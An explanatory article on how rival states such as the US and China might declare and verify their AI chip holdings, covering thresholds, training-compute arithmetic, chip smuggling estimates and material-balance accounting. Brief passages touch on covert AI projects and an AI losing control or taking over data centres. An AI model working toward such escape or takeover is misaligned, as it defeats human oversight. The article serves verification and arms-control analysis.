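# Mutual verification of AI compute holdings between rival states

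## What a state would have to prove

Mutual verification of AI compute holdings is an arrangement in which rival states tell each other how many AI chips they have and where, then check each other's claims. An AI chip is a specialised processor for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend. A state's compute holdings are all the AI chips on its territory, whoever owns them, and a declaration is its formal statement of their number and location. The arrangement borrows from arms control, where states have long exchanged counts of missiles and accounts of nuclear material.

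Suppose the United States and China exchange such lists. Each list states how many chips of each type are at each address, including military sites. Officials in each country read the other's list and ask what is missing. The host state is the one that opens itself to checking, and the inspecting state is the one that does the checking, so under a mutual agreement each state is both.

Training a model means using a large body of data to adjust the billions of numbers inside it, and running it means using those numbers to produce answers. Both require vast numbers of multiplications and additions, which an AI chip performs in parallel. Owners install the chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply computers with electricity, network connections and cooling. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site that draws 10 megawatts holds the equivalent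 of about 10,000 H100 chips, or one per kilowatt.

Chips differ in speed, so a bare count misleads. The H100-equivalent expresses any set of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. For each type of chip, one divides its processing rate r by that of the H100, multiplies by the number of chips n, and adds up the results:

H = n₁ × (r₁ / r_H100) + n₂ × (r₂ / r_H100) + …

A US export rule of November 2026 shows how different chips can be counted in a common unit. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, relaying a TechCrunch story, put the rule's size limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American regulatory measure of computing power, and equated that with about 750 H100s. Each H100 therefore counts as about 16,000 units, and a chip rated at 8,000 would count as half an H100. The unit is crude, since Nvidia's later H200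 has more memory than the H100 and does some work faster, yet has the same rating. Two governments would have to agree on the conversion before they exchanged lists, and for the other side's home-made chips they might have little evidence except the maker's own figures.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything the state declared is really there, and complete if the state declared everything it should have. A declaration of AI chips can therefore fail because a listed chip is absent or because a chip that is present is not listed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for rules about how states use AI chips, between checking declared uses and showing that there are no undeclared ones. The second task includes showing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered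 collection of chips.

Correctness is the easier standard to check, because inspectors know where to go. They visit the listed sites, count the chips and compare serial numbers, and they can check a random sample of entries instead of every chip. If a share f of the entries is false and inspectors check n entries at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If one entry in twenty is false, 59 checks give a 95% chance, and the number of checks needed is nearly the same for a list of ten thousand chips as for a list of a million. Inspectors with enough access can determine whether the list is correct, though chips can move between visits and a host may not want foreigners in a military computer hall.

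To prove that its declaration is complete, a state would have to show that it has no AI chips at undeclared sites. Random checks are much less effective for this, because inspectors have no list of hidden sites to sample from. If the missing chips were in one of 100,000 buildings large enough to house them, a thousand random visits, probably far more than any government would allow, would have a 1% chance of finding them. The inspecting state therefore needs evidence of where to look, which has to come from production records, satellite images, electricity use or someone who knows where the chips are.

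Finding one undeclared hall full of chips would disprove a state's claim to have declared everything, but searching a thousand warehouses and finding them empty would only make the claim somewhat more likely. An inspecting state can realistically hope only for confidence that any hidden stock above a certain size would have been found. Much therefore depends on the threshold quantity, the smallest hidden stock that the agreement treats as a serious violation.

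Published data give an idea of how much any ready-made list would leave out. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on the research organisation Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the facilities it had identified housed only about three million, or 15% of the total. A government might locate a larger share, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, and an intelligence service has other means.

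An incomplete declaration is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Chinese government may know where only some of these chips went. Even if it listed every chip it knew of, the list could fall well short, and American officials would struggle to tell whether the omissions were deliberate. An agreement would probably need to give states time to correct their first declarations without penalty.

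Outright refusal is simpler to deal with. Baker and colleagues point out that a state with something to hide may just stop cooperating, and that the parties could presume a violation when it does, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The parties could also define refusal itself as a breach. That gives inspectors some leverage when a state denies them access to a site, provided they already know the site exists.

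### The three tasks

The inspecting state has to find the chips that already exist, follow new ones from the factory into declared sites, and keep known ones from leaving monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten set out this division, building on a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. In both works, controlling a monitored site includes controlling what its chips compute. An agreement about holdings alone requires only that chips at these sites stay there unless the host reports their transfer or destruction.

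Simple bookkeeping connects the tasks. Let U₀ stand for the chips that the host left off its first declaration, N for new chips that have since slipped past the tracking, E for chips that have left monitored sites without a record, and F for hidden chips that inspectors have found or that have worn out. The hidden stock is

U = U₀ + N + E − F

If tracking works and nothing leaves the monitored sites, N and E are zero. Inspectors can then search for hidden chips at the start of the agreement, and the inspecting state's position improves over time because the hidden chips age and nobody can replace them. If some newly made chips escape tracking, the search has to continue for as long as the agreement lasts, because a state could pass every test on the day it signed and build up a secret stock afterwards.

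Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other controls do. As the amount of computing power needed for a violation shrinks, so does the facility that can hold it, and small facilities look like a great many ordinary buildings. Yet the eight published proposals they compared focus more on controlling known facilities than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Their own confidence in tracking is based only on technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. A government that kept inspectors out of its chip factories would make N as hard to determine as U₀.

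The ledger would also omit chips that a state's companies rent abroad. If a Chinese company rents computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, the chips belong to Malaysia's holdings, and even a complete Chinese declaration would leave them out. American officials already treat this as a gap in their export controls. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Before the rule, restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars had gone to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

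An agreement covering all the compute a state can use would therefore need help from third countries or a separate declaration of rented capacity. There is still a case for starting with the chips on a state's own territory, because its government can seize them in a crisis but loses a rented service as soon as the owner cuts the connection.

### Why states might want the lists

Verification matters mainly because restraint is dangerous when only one side practises it. A state that holds back its AI development makes a certain sacrifice in return for a promise, which is worth little if the rival may be hiding a large stock of chips. Baker and colleagues add that one-sided compliance may do little to reduce the danger from AI, since a system developed in the country that ignored the rules can cause damage across the world. In their view, American and Chinese lawmakers have already backed away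 from stricter regulation for fear of falling behind. Verification would weaken that excuse, but only if it covered hidden chips as well as declared ones.

Lists of compute holdings could be useful even without limits on those holdings. A government that does not know how much compute its rival has must plan around a guess, and cautious planners guess high. Verified figures, updated every year, would narrow the guess and give each side warning of a sudden build-up. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, includes the size of computing resources among the claims that states might want to verify. A false list that nobody could check would do harm, because it would make an understated figure look official.

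Some American strategists reject the whole approach. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. NIPP (2026) describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest as one over industrial inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. It argues that China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, and so gains when everybody else slows down.

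This is a better argument against capping chips than against counting them. If computing power helps decide the contest, a reliable figure for the rival's share is worth having. But a chip count leaves out talent, algorithms and what the chips are used for, and the side that believes it is ahead may see little benefit in revealing its holdings.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but no government is publicly known to have proposed or agreed to mutual declarations of AI chips. Confidential talks may have gone further.

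The present talks date back to the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks the planned discussion of AI safety among that meeting's most important results. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they did not discuss chip export controls. The two countries had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

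Xi's state visit to Washington that week formalized the arrangement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange by November. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November.

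The results of that exchange are only partly clear. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

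The commitments that followed were spoken. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

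Policymakers in Washington discuss chips mostly as goods to withhold or bargain with. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and tougher enforcement of controls on chips and computing power. Senators are considering proposals for chip tracking as part of export control. These would help American officials follow American chips abroad but would give Beijing no information about chips in the United States.

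The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a G20 "pact" on common AI standards in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need both American and Chinese consent. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Researchers have gone much further than governments. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training, with AI chips gathered in monitored facilities. In November 2026, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a more cautious survey of what the two countries might verify together. They judged that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and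 testing.

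## How much hidden hardware would matter

The two governments have to set the threshold quantity, the amount of hidden hardware that would matter, before any search begins. Without it, inspectors cannot tell when they have searched enough, and a crate of chips missing from a warehouse could cause the same crisis as a secret data centre.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear material, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a state could turn the material into a weapon within weeks, the agency aims to detect its loss within about a month.

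It is harder to set a threshold for chips than for plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, but nobody knows how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, and that amount changes as training methods improve. A small stock of chips can also perform as much computation as a large one if it runs for longer. Most proposals therefore start from the amount of computation in a training run (the complete training of one model), which a negotiator can convert into a number of chips.

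### From chips to training runs

Researchers measure training in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the individual multiplications and additions that a chip performs. The total for a training run is

C = n × p × u × t

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak number of operations per second for each chip, u is utilisation and t is the running time in seconds. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 1 because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

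An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3 days, 10²⁵ in about 29 days, 10²⁶ in nine and a half months and 10²⁷ in about 8 years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete either training run in about two weeks, but it would struggle to match the largest developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030.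 A covert laboratory would also need chips for experiments and failed runs, which estimates for finished models may leave out.

### Four proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in four proposed agreements, all from 2025. They are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Three also limit hardware directly, by its speed or the number of chips. The table converts speeds into H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Its last column uses the formula above to estimate how many hidden H100s, at 40% utilisation, could reach the amount of training compute that each proposal bans within a year.

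| Proposal | Training ban above | Training licence or monitoring above | Hardware ban above | Hardware licence or monitoring above | H100s that reach the training ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100s | about 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – | about 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s | about 80,000 |
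| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | about 80,000 |

The thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because the proposals would stop AI development at different points. Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task), argue for a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time an agreement comes into force. Their ban would prohibit any new training run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. The two proposals that set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would allow much larger models and rely on licences from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards.

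A low limit brings more organisations under inspection but gives inspectors more time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so their rule would cover many universities and medium-sized companies. A site with exactly 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach the level at which training requires monitoring, and about five years to reach the level at which it is banned. A data centre at the hardware ceiling would need eight years to reach the training ban under the rules of Miotti and colleagues, and nine and a half months under Aguirre's.

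A negotiator could use the same method to set a threshold quantity for hidden chips by choosing the training run to prevent, estimating how long a hidden site could operate before it was found, and solving the formula for n. If inspectors expect to find a site within three months instead of a year, the tolerable stock is four times as large. Satellites can pick out most data centres down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is far more than the 80 or 800 chips in the table's upper rows, so an agreement with those limits would have to depend on other evidence.

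### A share of the world's chips

The limits in the table are all absolute, so whether an amount of computing power is a violation doesn't depend on how much anyone else has. A relative threshold compares the hidden stock with the known stock. The best-known argument for a relative threshold comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development and open nearly all their chips to each other's inspectors, while the legal stock continues to grow.

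In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the world's stock. About half of that stock is used for AI research at that point, so the covert project's chips equal about 0.5% of the amount used for research.

In absolute terms this is an enormous violation. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour and a half and 10²⁷ in about two months. The scenario nevertheless predicts that the project would progress slowly, because it treats computing power as a key driver of AI research and the covert team would have so little of it. In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers estimated that the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.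 The project would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research, because inspectors would be monitoring what those systems did.

The same author gave the project about a 10% chance of developing AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040, and put the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* similarly argues that a state hiding 1.5% of its own chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario's text. All these figures come from the group's own modelling and cannot be tested against any past agreement.

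The size of the hidden share is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts about 99% of AI computing power in large sites that states could declare. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for, even after allowing for owners whom researchers could probably trace. That is about 5% of the present world stock, or twenty times the share in the scenario. One government is very unlikely to control them all, but the relative argument works only if chip accounting can first reduce the unexplained share to a small fraction.

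Some critics deny that a small share of the world's chips means slow progress. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario, one commenter argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. In that case 500,000 chips would be plenty, however many the rest of the world had. A scenario author replied to a similar objection that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading models use have been rare. That makes it reasonable to think the danger is small in any one year, but it is less reassuring for an agreement meant to last decades.

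The value of hidden chips also depends on the rules for declared ones. A scenario author conceded to the AI Futures Project's readers that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might give a large one under a complete shutdown, because lawful AI research would stand still while the covert team improved its algorithms tenfold or even a hundredfold. The critic who had proposed destroying the world's chip factories disagreed. He thought a covert AI would gain little in a world without large data centres or robot factories to take over, and that most of the hidden chips would fail after about five years.

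A relative threshold suits an agreement that only counts chips. Such an agreement is meant to give each government a fair idea of its rival's strength, and an error of 0.25% would probably be smaller than the error in converting different chips into H100-equivalents. A relative threshold is a poor guide if governments fear that a covert project will lose control of its AI or use it to design a biological weapon, because the other side's larger stock might help it respond but would not necessarily prevent the damage. An agreement meant to prevent such accidents or attacks needs an absolute limit, even though small stocks are difficult to find.

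### Why the threshold keeps falling

Whatever number the parties choose will age. Developers keep finding training methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. In 2024, researchers associated with Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, a fall by a factor of nearly three each year. If C₀ is the computation needed today and g the yearly factor, the amount needed after y years is

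C = C₀ / gʸ

If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a result that takes a month on 10,000 H100s today would take a month on about 40 in five years. Astral Codex Ten warns that models which now require city-sized data centres may eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, and that anybody could then be hiding enough hardware for them.

That calculation may exaggerate what a small covert project could do. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress comes from methods that help only with large amounts of computing power. If so, a team with a few dozen chips would benefit much less than the average suggests. An agreement could also slow the fall by restricting research into more efficient training, as Scher and colleagues propose, although such a restriction is harder to verify than a limit on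 chips.

Better chips let the same allowance of computing power fit into fewer machines and a smaller building. They don't increase the allowance, because a threshold in H100-equivalents counts each chip by its speed. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, performs a little over twice as many operations per second, so fewer than 5,000 of them equal 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that future training may run partly on consumer graphics cards, which most definitions of an AI chip leave out.

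The third pressure comes from distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes a different batch of data and calculates how to change the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The groups must combine their results before the next step, which requires very fast connections and favours a single large building. Newer methods let each site take a hundred or more steps alone before sending the others a summary of its changes. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that a refined version could train models with billions of parameters to about the same quality with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

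Models have already been trained across distant sites on a modest scale. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s at a time across three continents. The chips ran at 36 to 41% of peak speed, close to the 40% this section assumes for a single site. In 2026 a project called Covenant trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), with participants who could join or leave freely.

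A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP by that rule, and Covenant's model took nearly 5 × 10²³. Covenant's total is about half the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, but only 1/200 of 10²⁶. Nobody has publicly trained a leading model this way. The participants also didn't need to hide, whereas a covert network would have to conceal both its buildings and its data traffic.

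The size of individual sites matters to a verifier as much as the total. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Even five sites with 16 H100s each, all exempt from monitoring under the 16-chip rule, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year. A threshold quantity should therefore apply to a state's whole hidden stock, because a violator could evade a per-site limit by dividing its chips among many sites.

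### Running AI agents

A state might also hide chips to run AI models. It could take a model that somebody has already trained, legally or otherwise, and run many copies of it as agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents might conduct research, write software or attack computer networks. A FLOP limit on training does not restrict inference, which is the running of a finished model.

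Inference needs far less hardware than training for each useful result. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and an H100 runs at only 10% of its peak speed, each chip produces about 500 tokens per second. The 10% figure is low because inference tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. If an agent writes 50 tokens per second, ten agents can share a chip, and 10,000 hidden H100s could run 100,000 agents at once. A model that used twice as many parameters per token would halve that number.

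AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by the same forecasting group, makes the more extreme projection that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast assumes rapid progress in algorithms and specialised chips, and may well be wrong about the date. But if agents of anything like that quality existed, a stock of chips too small to train them could still be worth hiding, because it could run them.

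Agents also suit scattered sites better than training does, because most of them can work without constantly communicating with each other. Scher and Thiergart expected that agreements might eventually have to cover inference for reasons like this. A limit on hidden chips has an advantage over a limit on training runs because it applies whatever the chips are doing. The parties would still have to decide how many hidden agents each could tolerate, and a state that feared them more than a secret training run might insist on a much lower limit.

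## Accounting for the chips that already exist

An inspecting state can check whether any chips are missing before it starts looking for them. It adds up the chips that should be in the country and subtracts those that inspectors have counted. Nuclear inspectors call this ledger a material balance. For AI chips it is

M = P + I + S − X − D − V

where M is the number of unaccounted chips, P is domestic production, I recorded imports, S smuggled arrivals, X exports, D scrapped chips and V the chips that inspectors have found. All the terms run up to one agreed cut-off date. If they were exact, M would equal the hidden stock. In practice most of them are estimates, and M also contains everybody's mistakes.

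Consider a hypothetical country, with invented figures. The standard error of each entry is the typical size of the mistake in it.

| Term (hypothetical) | Chips | Standard error | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 1,200,000 | 100,000 | Chipmakers' output and sales |
| Imports | 800,000 | 40,000 | Sellers' accounts, export licences, customs |
| Smuggled arrivals | 400,000 | 150,000 | Court cases, journalism, dealers |
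| Exports | 50,000 | 10,000 | Customs, foreign buyers |
| Scrapped chips | 150,000 | 75,000 | Owners' equipment registers |
| Found by inspectors | 2,100,000 | 20,000 | Inspectors' own counts |

The balance leaves 100,000 chips unaccounted for. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the balance is the square root of the sum of the squared individual standard errors, or about 200,000 chips. An honest country with records this poor would show a gap of 100,000 or more about three times in ten.

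If the inspecting state accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest host, it should raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or about 330,000 chips. But a host hiding 330,000 chips would trigger that alarm only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the hidden stock has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or about 660,000 chips in total. That many H100s running at 40% utilisation could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks.

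A published 90% range is one that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range spans 3.3 standard errors, so its width is roughly the smallest shortfall that the estimate could reliably reveal.

The error in estimating smuggled arrivals accounts for most of the total error. Halving it would lower the smallest detectable stock from 660,000 to about 500,000, while perfect counting by the inspectors would make almost no difference.

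### What the public figures count

The nearest public equivalent to such a ledger is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates how much of the world's AI computing power each large company owns. Epoch AI estimates sales mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, then assigns the chips to owners, drawing on company statements and analysts' reports. The ownership estimates it published in April 2026 run to the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since then. Epoch AI last updated its separate sales data on 24 November 2026.

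Koopmanschap and Barten took their world total of 20.2 million chips from the ownership data. Besides the 15.7 million traced to named companies, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. The paper gives these figures in chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

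ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, lists about 3.2 million Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers obtained legally, with the combined computing power of about 1.16 million H100s. Inspectors would have nearly three times as many chips to count as the H100-equivalent figure suggests. An agreement should count chips by type and then convert the totals to H100 equivalents, because otherwise a dispute about how fast a chip runs would look like a dispute about how many exist.

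Most of the 3.36 million in the "other" group are probably not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects outside the United States, and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. An intelligence service with access to purchase records could trace many of these. But until 30 April, when Epoch AI added a separate smuggling estimate (*Changelog*, 2026), the group probably also included most of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China.

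Ownership data also don't reliably show where chips are located, since American companies run data centres in many countries. Epoch AI's newer import database uses customs and production data instead. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. In the ownership data, Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the world total, or nearly 9% when Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips is added. The higher figure roughly matches the 10% estimate for China, although the two datasets cover different periods.

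### China's legal imports and home production

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's chip holdings, because the seller, the exporting government and both countries' customs services keep records. American export controls have made these imports easier to count, because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers and outsiders can estimate their numbers from the company's reported Chinese revenue. ChinaTalk estimates all legal purchases at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that computing power comes from about 1.5 million H20s. Most of the uncertainty concerns the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before October 2022 without a separate Chinese version.

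Customs records alone would give a much vaguer answer. World Trade Atlas warns that international product codes group AI chips with ordinary processors, memory and personal computers. Officials would need the underlying invoices, which importers and customs services hold.

Domestic production is harder for foreigners to check. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, which supply most of China's domestically made AI computing power, and relies mainly on the contract manufacturer SMIC to make them. Neither company publishes a full count. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that China had acquired about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs since early 2024, with the combined computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on analysts and press reports, and assumes that the company sold everything it made. That assumption matters little for a count of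 China's holdings, which would include unsold chips anyway.

These shipments imply a total of roughly 1.9 million working dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), counting two for each 910C. SMIC did not make all of them, because Huawei obtained some from abroad through intermediaries. Shipment estimates also miss finished dies waiting for memory or assembly. Records of SMIC's wafer starts and rejected dies, and of Huawei's memory purchases, would narrow the estimate a good deal.

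Epoch AI's earlier article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a report that Huawei had made only 200,000 910Bs in 2024. Either output rose very steeply afterwards or that figure was too low. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

By ChinaTalk's count, nine smaller Chinese makers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, had sold about 1.2 million chips. That is nearly as many as Huawei had sold, but it adds only about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers no Chinese maker except Huawei, so its ownership data omit these chips. ChinaTalk estimates that all domestic chips total 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how to convert Chinese chips into H100-equivalents. Inspectors could avoid the conversion by counting each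 type of chip separately.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates are closer in the number of chips than in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the recently smuggled chips were Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips.

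Epoch AI estimated the trade from both the exporting and receiving ends. On the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for exaggeration and failed deliveries, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a middle value of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this guess. If investigators know of 200,000 diverted chips, the true total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

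On the Chinese side, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024. It multiplied the two figures and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. Individual deals vary just as widely. CNAS (2025), a report from an American think tank, mentions one smuggler's $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s.

The export-side method gave a middle estimate of about 530,000, and the dealer-side method gave about 700,000. The two methods draw on some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Averaging them also produced a narrower range than either gave alone. An inspecting state would be wise to plan with the wider ranges from the separate methods.

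The largest known case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. In 2026 US prosecutors accused them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-equipped servers to an intermediary that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI converts this into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, half the total in its list of allegations. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025. For the rest, prosecutors say that the intermediary had no capacity to store or use most of what it bought. These were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate. In response to the indictment, ChinaTalk raised its middle estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

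Journalists have also found what amounts to a failed material balance at Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a study of diverted chips, puts the imports at $4.6 billion and suggests that some of the firm's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The roughly 50,000 missing chips might have gone to China, or been in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

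Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling that does not depend on catching smugglers. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, though some of the servers may have contained none. The larger figure comes from China's customs service, so Beijing may know about many chips that American officials have lost track of, and selling them is legal inside China.

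### Exports, scrap and the count itself

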